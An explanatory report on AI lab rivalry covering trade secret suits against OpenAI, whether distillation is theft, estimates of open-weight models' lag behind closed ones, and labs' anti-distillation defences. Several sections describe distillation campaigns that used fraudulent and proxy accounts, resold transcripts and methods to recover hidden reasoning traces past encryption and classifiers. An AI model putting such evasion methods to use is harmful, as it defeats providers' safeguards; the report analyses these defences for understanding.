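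xAI then sued OpenAI too, arguing that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts. Besides Li, it accused another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code before joining OpenAI, and it pointed out that the same OpenAI recruiter had contacted several of the eight through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI replied that xAI did not even allege that OpenAI itself had acquired, used or known about any secret. On 24 February 2026 Judge Lin agreed and dismissed the case, but let xAI try again.

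xAI would have had an easier case against OpenAI in states whose courts accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a company argue that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use its secrets. California's courts reject the doctrine because it would in effect bring back noncompete agreements. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, xAI had also undermined its own case. The restraining order barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that Li no longer held any of its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew the job offer. Since Li never started work there, the court had no reason to infer that OpenAI had used anything Li took.

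xAI's second attempt came down to a single meeting. It alleged that Li had disclosed its reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques for Grok 4 in a presentation to OpenAI during recruitment. These are exactly the secrets that a competing lab would most want. Judge Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend its complaint. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) puts her reasoning, asking a recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

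Mondaq describes two problems with xAI's case. First, xAI could not show that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing a trade secret. Li had allegedly shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but the engineers might have thought the word referred to the recruitment process. Second, even if Li disclosed secrets, OpenAI had only received them, and the court held that acquiring a secret requires some action by the accused company.

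xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). On the same day OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than a million dollars of its legal costs. If the ruling survives, a lab in California that listens while a candidate volunteers a competitor's methods will face little risk under this law, as long as it doesn't ask for them or go on to use them. The candidate could still face a suit like the one against Li.

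Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July, accusing a former Apple engineer, Chang Liu, of keeping an Apple laptop and using it to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also says that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple employee, asked candidates to bring actual parts and prototypes to interviews. These accusations concern electronics, not AI training, and Apple has yet to prove them. But they include a claim that xAI had been unable to make, that OpenAI actively sought secrets. In its defense, OpenAI can cite an earlier California case, which Apple won as the defendant, where the court held that employees may use their own knowledge for a new employer.

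Prosecutors won a clearer case of copying in January 2026, when a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had cited Ding's arrest, on accusations of stealing AI code from Google. The files mostly concerned the chips, data centres and software that Google uses to run AI, so even this case is weak evidence of how often training recipes leak.

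### Proving that a lab used a stolen method

If xAI's case had gone further, xAI would eventually have had to show that one of OpenAI's models used a stolen method. In ordinary cases, courts can infer use from evidence that anyone can see. In one case, a competitor's software had the same odd bugs as the program it had allegedly copied. In another, the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive of taking its code to a new company, AllRide. Ten weeks after another senior employee left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed so quickly. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the middle of the roof, like WeRide but unlike most competitors. The court granted WeRide a preliminary injunction.

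Beck Reed Riden suggests that an AI company could likewise cite a rival's speed as evidence of theft. But quick success is weak evidence when several groups are trying the same thing. DeepSeek released its own preview ten weeks after o1-preview, and a judge might have thought that too short for independent work, yet Moonshot developed a very similar method at about the same time.

A stolen training recipe also leaves less visible evidence than a radar on a roof. If DAPO's four changes had been secret, a competitor could have used them all without its model's users noticing, because many other training improvements would produce similar scores. The decisive evidence would be in the competitor's code, experiment logs and internal messages. A company can normally demand these only after its case survives a motion to dismiss, which requires a plausible account of what happened.

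An award needn't be proportional to the size of the secret, so companies still sue. Mondaq cites a count of 1,552 new federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024, and says cases involving AI have risen sharply.

### Whether copying outputs is theft

Trade secret law is hard to apply to distillation because the developer takes no files. It pays for access to a model, asks it questions and trains on the answers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* lays out the arguments for and against applying the law to distillation and finds no published decision directly on the question.

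The argument that distillation is lawful rests on reverse engineering. Anyone may buy a machine, study it and build a competing one, and an API customer who distills a model seems to do much the same. A lab can also hardly call a single answer secret when it sells answers to the public.

A lab could reply that its secret is the model's learned abilities as a whole, which cost billions of dollars to produce. Someone who buys a machine owns it and can take it apart, but the lab deliberately keeps the model's weights on its own computers and shows customers only one answer at a time. On this view, someone who collects millions of answers to rebuild those abilities is taking something the lab chose not to sell.

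The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Although anyone could see each quote for free, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that taking so much of the underlying database could count as misappropriation, since "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". Anthropic makes a similar-sounding accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it says conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

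The comparison is limited because someone who collects enough insurance quotes ends up with a large part of the database itself, while a student model trained on Claude's answers has different weights, often a different design, and only some of the teacher's abilities. The lab would have to tell the court exactly which secret the student now contains. Courts increasingly want a precise description at the start of a case, and labs do not fully understand how their own models produce their answers. A court in California also does not have to follow the Eleventh Circuit.

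A claim for breach of contract is simpler. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's terms contain similar restrictions. A developer who accepts such terms and then trains a competing model on the outputs has breached the contract, whether or not the outputs contain a trade secret. It is unsettled whether the breach also turns lawful reverse engineering into improper means. A lab should have a stronger argument if the developer used false names or fraudulent accounts, because the statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means.

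Under either theory, the lab has to prove that the developer trained on the outputs. A defendant might say that it only used the teacher to check its own model, which also involves sending many prompts and saving the replies. Elon Musk made a similar point in 2026 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, calling it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own, but he also admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Few defendants are likely to admit this, and without an admission a lab would again need the other company's internal records.

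Former employees could make distillation more effective. Beck Reed Riden imagines an engineer who leaves a frontier lab knowing which prompts best bring out its model's special abilities, and then directs a competitor's distillation. Even if every query were permissible and the engineer took no files, the list of prompts could be a trade secret. Because it would be a fairly ordinary one, a court might find this case easier than one about the outputs alone.

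Whether a lab relies on contract or trade secret law matters most for people who had no part in the copying. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a start-up that downloads an open-weight model distilled from another lab's model has made no promise to that lab. Trade secret law can apply to later users who knew, or had reason to know, that someone else had obtained the secret improperly. If courts decided that a distilled model contains the original model's secrets, a public accusation by the original developer alone might give every company building on the distilled model reason to know.

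## How many months the followers are behind

Outsiders rarely see a training method move from one lab to another, so researchers who want to know how quickly followers catch up compare finished models instead. To calculate the lag, they take the follower's best score so far, find the first frontier model that scored at least as high, and count the days since that model's release:

lag on day t = t − release date of the first frontier model with a score of at least s

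Here, s is the best score any follower's model has reached by day t. If t is the day the follower's model came out, the result is the lag at release.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro on two dates

Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of the analysis, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and that Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to do at least as well. Counting back 93 days puts Fable 5.1's release on 1 September. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so its lag at release was 64 days. No open-weight model beat 337 over the next 29 days, and the lag grew to 93 days.

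The lag grows by a day every day until a follower sets a new best score, and then it drops. Suppose followers release a better model every 90 days, and each one is 60 days behind when it comes out. Between releases, the lag climbs from 60 to 150 days and averages 105. Measuring the lag only on release days therefore makes followers look closer than averaging it over all days.

The lag in days doesn't depend on how many points ahead the leader is. Claude Fable 5.2, the top model on 3 December, scored 368. If it had scored 338, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been 93 days behind. Some researchers therefore also report the gap in points.

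The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Raschka counts from the publication of the weights, which gives a lag of 95 days. Counting from the announcement would give 84 days.

Raschka also needed a scale that stays the same over time. The tests in the well-known Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, change between versions, so Raschka used the company's Progress Index instead. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a page comparing open-weight models, describes the Progress Index as an estimate from item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models that took different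 tests can share a scale.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI has published several estimates of the lag, most of them using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis instead divided the history of language models into eras, chose benchmarks to suit each, and timed how long open-weight models took to pass the first closed model of the era.

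*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured cybersecurity skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Estimate | Followers | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | best open-weight models since January 2023 | ECI | 3.5 months, or "around 3" in the headline |
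| Epoch AI, with data to December 2025 | best Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | average of 7 months, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open-weight models from January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | first open-weight model to pass o1 | reasoning benchmarks | 8.5 months |
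| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | first open-weight models to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | agent benchmarks | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | open-weight models | length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 93 days, or about 3 months |

### Why they disagree

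Estimates disagree partly because they track different followers. Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models is twice its first average for open-weight models, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, from the summer of 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. During those weeks open-weight models had no lag, but Chinese models did. By late 2026 the Chinese models had the smaller lag, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about 12 weeks further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

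The estimated lag also depends on the rule for a tie. To allow for error in its scores, Epoch AI recalculates the whole index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. In the May 2026 estimate, an open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. The average lag under this rule is four months. If the open-weight model's main score has to be higher, the average rises to six months.

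Such a rule can change the measured lag a lot, as Kimi K2.6 shows. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and its ECI score is 151.6. The first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, which Google had released 153 days earlier. If differences of up to 2.6 points count as noise, however, Kimi K2.6 ties with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro. The first closed model clearly ahead of it is then Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, and the lag falls to 74 days. Epoch AI's figure of four months therefore means that the follower's score is not clearly different from that of a closed model four months older, while six months means that the follower has probably caught up with a closed model six months older.

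Epoch AI describes the gap in 2026, 4 months, as slightly larger than the 3.5 months it estimated in October 2025. This is weak evidence that followers have fallen further behind, because the earlier figure is an average over capability levels and the later one is an average over days. The earlier estimate's 90 per cent confidence interval, 1.1 to 5.3 months, also includes 4 months.

The largest differences between estimates of the lag come from the choice of test. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, is a good example because many people tested it. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks lag on the Intelligence Index. NIST's AI testing centre ran its own evaluations, comparing GLM-5.2 with particular closed models. The lags in the NIST rows below are calculated from the models' release dates.

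| Source | Test | Closed model with a similar or just lower score | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| NIST | cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| NIST | overall capability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | agent benchmarks | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
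| AISI | simulated attacks on networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

AISI found a longer lag on long tasks than on short ones. One of its simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep working through a long plan. It considers these results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

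Estimates of DeepSeek-V4 Pro's lag vary even more. On the Intelligence Index it was 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag yaroslavvb has recorded. On AISI's short tasks it was 5 months behind, and in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months old.

Followers are sometimes further behind in specialised skills than overall, but not always. NIST found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, while Epoch AI put followers four months behind in general and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Timing may explain the difference. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity skill that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before that jump, and Epoch AI's October figure suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with it either. Epoch AI found a similar lag in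 visual reasoning in September, when it put open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of assembling IKEA furniture.

An index can also hide opposite trends. Doubleword's *Prediction* repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and indexes from Artificial Analysis. In coding, open-weight models went from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other measures their lag grew moderately. The average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. An index weighted heavily toward coding would therefore show followers catching up quickly, even though they were falling further behind in most other areas.

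All the figures in the table of main estimates describe the best available models, which few people can run themselves. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it uses at least 64 chips (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year.

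### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues say that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. They also give the average time between releases by the leading labs, and this interval fell even faster. The last column of this table shows the catch-up time divided by that interval. The 17 months for the first era runs from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, to July 2024.

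| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that passed it | Closing time | Days between frontier releases | Closing time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1 | R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 | 2.9 |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 | 3.6 |

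Followers are catching up much faster in months, but they are no closer than in 2024, and may be further behind, when the gap is counted in frontier releases. Both trends are uncertain because there are only three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose where each begins. For example, if the third era starts with GPT-5.2, the gap in months falls by noticeably less than half from the second era.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lambert judged in Interconnects that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated four months or more, with a median guess of six. Mowshowitz agreed that the gap had shrunk in months, but added that "the months are denser now". If frontier models now improve twice as fast as they once did, a follower three months behind lacks as much progress as one six months behind used to.

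Mozilla's estimate makes the conversion between time and capability explicit. It uses data from the research group METR, which measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla also found that open-weight models were improving faster, with the length doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open-weight models would overtake the closed ones after

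log₂(1.74) ÷ (1 ÷ 3.9 − 1 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 11 months

or in the summer of 2027. This is a reason to distrust the trends more than a forecast. A follower that relies on the leader's work can improve faster for a while, but will find it much harder to keep the pace once it has nobody ahead to learn from. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

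AISI has better evidence that the gap has really narrowed, at least in cybersecurity. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for newer models.

### Training for the test

Followers may look closer than they are because they train towards well-known benchmarks. A developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, and the score then rises more than the model's general ability. *How far behind are open models?* looked for this effect by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It found that open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

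The time it took to match o1 also varied with how familiar the test was. On the Progress Index, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. On the reasoning benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, open-weight models hadn't caught up after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

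Kimi K3 raised the same suspicion. It outscored Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agent benchmarks, but the firm's staff kept using Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. Mowshowitz pointed out that Moonshot reported all of Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than its competitors used. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it was far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics.

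The four-month difference between public and private benchmarks is probably too large to use as a correction, because private benchmarks may also test different skills, including ones that followers have less reason to work on. Closed labs train for public benchmarks too, so the lag looks shorter only if followers' scores are inflated more than theirs. AISI's own tests are less likely to have inflated scores than the popular benchmarks, and the lag on them is still 4 to 7 months. The lag on public benchmarks is therefore best read as a lower limit, and the true lag may be a few months longer.

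### Models that the public can't see

Leading labs don't always release their most capable models, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low as a result. The lag between two finished models depends on how long each company waited:

lag between finished models = lag at release + leader's delay − follower's delay

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training. For Anthropic's Mythos, Cloutier and colleagues assume that training finished in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. If Fable 5.1 was also released 114 days after its training finished, and Moonshot took 30 days to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the two models were released 64 days apart but finished training 148 days apart. Neither delay is known, but the example shows that release delays can affect the estimated lag more than the gap between releases does.

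Release delays have varied a lot, and changes in their length affect the public lag. If a lab holds its next model back for two extra months of safety testing, and followers carry on as before, the public lag shrinks by two months even though no follower has improved. If the lab then returns to quick releases, the lag grows again. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are nothing new, so they can't explain why the lag has shrunk, but that follows only if the delays stay about the same length.

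Release dates are the right way to measure the lag AISI wants to know about, which is how long defenders can use the best closed models before anyone can download an equally capable one without safeguards. They are a poor guide to how quickly labs learn from one another, because a lab may have been using a method for most of a year before the public sees the result.

### What a score can't date

Even a perfect measurement of lag would not show when a method spread, because a follower can also catch up by copying outputs, building a larger model or buying training tasks that the leaders paid for first. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 owes many of its gains to its size of 2.8 trillion parameters, and that Moonshot is closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in pretraining. If so, a single lag figure for Kimi K3 combines a shorter lag in later training with a longer one in pretraining.

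A lab's lag on benchmarks can be much longer than the time a method took to reach it. DeepSeek had reinforcement learning for reasoning working by January 2025, only four months after o1-preview, but it didn't pass o1 on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks until May. To measure how fast a method spread, researchers would need to know when each lab first used it, which they can learn only from papers, internal records or former staff.

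## Whether a lab can stop others from training on its outputs

A frontier lab could try to lengthen its lead by keeping other developers from training on its models' outputs. But it also sells those outputs, and the same qualities make them useful to customers and to student models. A full proof helps both a mathematician checking a theorem and a developer collecting training data in mathematics. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that both would be worse off if the model left out steps. A defence is therefore worth having only if it harms distillers much more than it harms honest customers.

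### Hiding and encrypting the reasoning

Labs have concentrated on protecting reasoning traces, which usually teach a student model more than answers alone. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown customers only summaries of Claude's reasoning. An agent also reveals some of its reasoning in the remarks it writes between actions. In Fable 5, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces most of these remarks with shorter paraphrases, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). To test its defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts of real use. The defences clearly reduced what these students gained in programming and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. In its own report, Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

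OpenAI has studied how much a distiller loses by seeing only summaries of a model's reasoning. It trained two copies of one student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one using the exact reasoning traces and the other using what customers see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy trained on the exact traces usually did better after the first fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computation OpenAI tested. With less computation, the other copy did better.

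Javaheri and colleagues found something similar in mathematics with much smaller models. Neither summaries nor mildly altered traces held a student model back much once it was trained further with reinforcement learning. Any developer able to build a competitive model would do that extra training, so hiding traces probably makes distillation more expensive without preventing it.

Honest customers can no longer check how a model reached its answer. Hartman and colleagues add that a summary can introduce false statements or obscure a key step.

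A lab that hides a trace still needs it when the conversation continues, because the model uses its earlier reasoning. To avoid storing every trace, the lab can give the customer an encrypted copy, which the customer's software sends back with the next request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes OpenAI's version of this.

Some outsiders obtained hidden reasoning anyway in the summer of 2026. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot recovered Claude's traces. Independent researchers obtained traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and told the companies. After the companies responded, the researchers could no longer repeat the attack. OpenAI also reported a campaign against its own models in July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators did not break the company's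 encryption or get into a database. It attributes the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

OpenAI responded by banning or restricting fraudulent accounts, tightening its sign-up controls and strengthening the protection of hidden reasoning, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports an internal test with automated attackers. On average, the attackers recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Their success rate at recovering the reasoning for the request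 in progress fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

If the 0.2 per cent rate held for every request, a distiller who sent a million would still get 2,000 traces, twice as many as s1 used. But collecting 600,000 traces, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1, would take 300 million requests instead of about 1.1 million at the old rate, and that many failures would be hard to miss. The test also did not cover final answers, which the customer still receives.

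OpenAI also has to extend the same protections to copies of its models that other companies host. Until it does, a distiller can look for the least protected route to the same model.

### Watching accounts and prompts

A single request rarely shows what the sender wants. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of asking a model to grade an answer and explain its criteria. A distiller can train on the explanation, but developers also make such requests when testing their own software. A thousand similar requests from related accounts reveal more. Javaheri and colleagues think it is important to develop defences that judge requests in batches, but expect this to be difficult because distillers spread their requests over many accounts in different places. They infer from the published reports that existing defences of this kind mostly find campaigns after the fact.

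Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it uses account metadata to find networks of proxy accounts, which pass on requests for someone else. It then tries to identify the organisation behind a network so that it can act against all of its accounts at once. Banning accounts piecemeal has limited effect. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

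Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country such as China or Russia, and it bans accounts that fail. Identity checks work against accounts opened under fake identities, but some proxy services use API keys stolen from real companies, whose accounts could pass. The checks also burden honest customers whose accounts look unusual.

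A lab has to store requests to judge them together. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, mainly to recognise cyberattacks and weapons work spread over many requests. Customers whose contracts promised that Anthropic would store nothing would lose that protection. A lab would need similar records to detect distillation this way.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and punishes persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and bills for blocked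 queries.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's estimate that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, a fall of 90 to 99 per cent. This doesn't mean that distillers learned 90 per cent less from Claude, because they could still train on its answers and summaries. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so the real fall would be smaller if distillers were using a method it had not discovered. The estimate is good evidence that known ways of getting reasoning traces stopped working well, but weaker evidence about distillation as a whole.

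Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Suppose that this is a share of legitimate requests, that one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, and that the classifier catches all of those. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, it would block 1,000 requests from distillers and 999 legitimate ones in every million. The true ratio depends on how common distillation is, but at Claude's scale even a low error rate can affect many people. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

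### Resold transcripts

A developer can get Claude's outputs without opening an account by buying other people's conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries such as third-party apps and routing services. These intermediaries had recorded their users' exchanges with Claude and sold them. Operators of proxy services also often save conversations without their users' knowledge or consent.

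According to Anthropic, MiniMax built its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect training data.

Account checks do little to stop an intermediary from selling transcripts. The people asking the questions want answers for their own work, so their prompts look normal, and the company that trains on the transcripts need never contact Anthropic. Closing the intermediary's accounts stops new conversations but can't recover those already sold, and Anthropic's terms of service may not bind the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives this trade as one reason to doubt that labs can stop distillation entirely.

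Conversations with real users may even make better training data than invented prompts, because they cover what customers actually ask for. Anthropic says that Xiaomi used its own customers' conversations as prompts for Claude, apparently for this reason.

A resold transcript contains only what the original customer saw, so defences that change the text itself, such as summarising the reasoning, still work after a resale.

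### Outputs that teach less

Researchers have tried to go further by having a model write text that people can use but students learn little from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed doing this as the teacher picks each token. With p(y) for the probability the teacher gives to a possible next token y, the altered teacher picks y with a probability proportional to

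exp[log p(y) ÷ T + λ × Δ(y)]

T is the temperature. Δ(y) measures how much training on y would harm a student, and λ sets how strongly this affects the choice. When λ is zero, the teacher generates text as usual.

The lab doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it estimates the harm with a small model of its own, the proxy student. If θ stands for the proxy's weights, q(y) for the probability it gives to y, η for the learning rate and ℓ for its loss on a set of test problems, then

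Δ(y) = ℓ(θ + η × gradient of log q(y)) − ℓ(θ)

This is the proxy's loss after one training step on y, minus its loss before. A positive value means training on y makes the proxy worse at the problems.

Computing this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues therefore make a second copy of the proxy and move its weights a small step, ε times the gradient of ℓ, in the direction that makes it worse at the problems. If q′ is this spoiled copy's probability, then approximately

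Δ(y) ≈ η × [log q′(y) − log q(y)] ÷ ε

The lab only has to run both copies on the text so far. Tokens become more likely if the spoiled copy gives them a higher probability than the original does, and less likely otherwise.

In the train example, the teacher gave "take" a probability of 0.6, "subtract" 0.3 and "that" 0.1. Suppose λ × Δ is −0.5 for "take", +0.5 for "subtract" and 0 for "that". At a temperature of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. The sentence still makes sense whichever token comes next, but over thousands of tokens the sampling favours text that is worse for training a student.

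In one test, students trained on the altered teacher's traces did worse than students with no distillation, while the teacher still reached 70 per cent accuracy. Raising the temperature until the traces were equally unhelpful reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20 per cent. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the method can work even when the lab doesn't know which model will be trained on its outputs.

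These students trained on every trace equally, though, and a real distiller can be choosier. Allouah and colleagues tested a student that gave more weight to the traces that helped it most. They also tried a cheaper defence called Product-of-Experts, in which the probability of each token is proportional to

p(y)^(1 − γ) × q(y)^γ

This pulls the teacher towards what the small proxy would have written, and the lab can compute it without gradients. The table gives the accuracy of teachers and students in per cent, and the time the teacher took to write its traces relative to the time with no defence.

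| Test | Defence | Teacher | Student that weights all traces equally | Student that adapts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 times |
| GSM8K | antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 times |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 times |
| MATH | none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 times |
| MATH | antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 times |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 times |

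Antidistillation sampling lowered an adaptive student's GSM8K score by about 5 points. It also lowered accuracy for honest customers by about 5 points and made them wait nearly three times as long. Allouah and colleagues regard these student scores as a lower limit on what a distiller could achieve, because a distiller could do more than reweight the traces it already has.

The alterations can also be easy to see. Hartman and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling often produced ungrammatical sentences and loops, with about 600 repeated tokens in an average trace. A distiller can filter such text out, and an honest reader will notice it. The right strength also depends heavily on the subject. In their tests, a strength of λ = 0.08 lowered the teacher's accuracy from 54.7 to 53.8 per cent on MATH, but from 88.9 to 38.6 per cent on GSM8K. A commercial model receives every kind of prompt,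 so a single setting is unlikely to suit them all.

Their own method, Thought Anchor Removals (TARS), edits the trace after the model has finished. It uses the model's internal attention to find sentences that strongly influence the rest of the trace, and deletes mainly those used for planning, expressing doubt or checking earlier work, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The final answer stays the same, so the teacher loses no accuracy. Students learned less as TARS deleted more sentences. The method also remained effective against two simple countermeasures that weakened antidistillation sampling.

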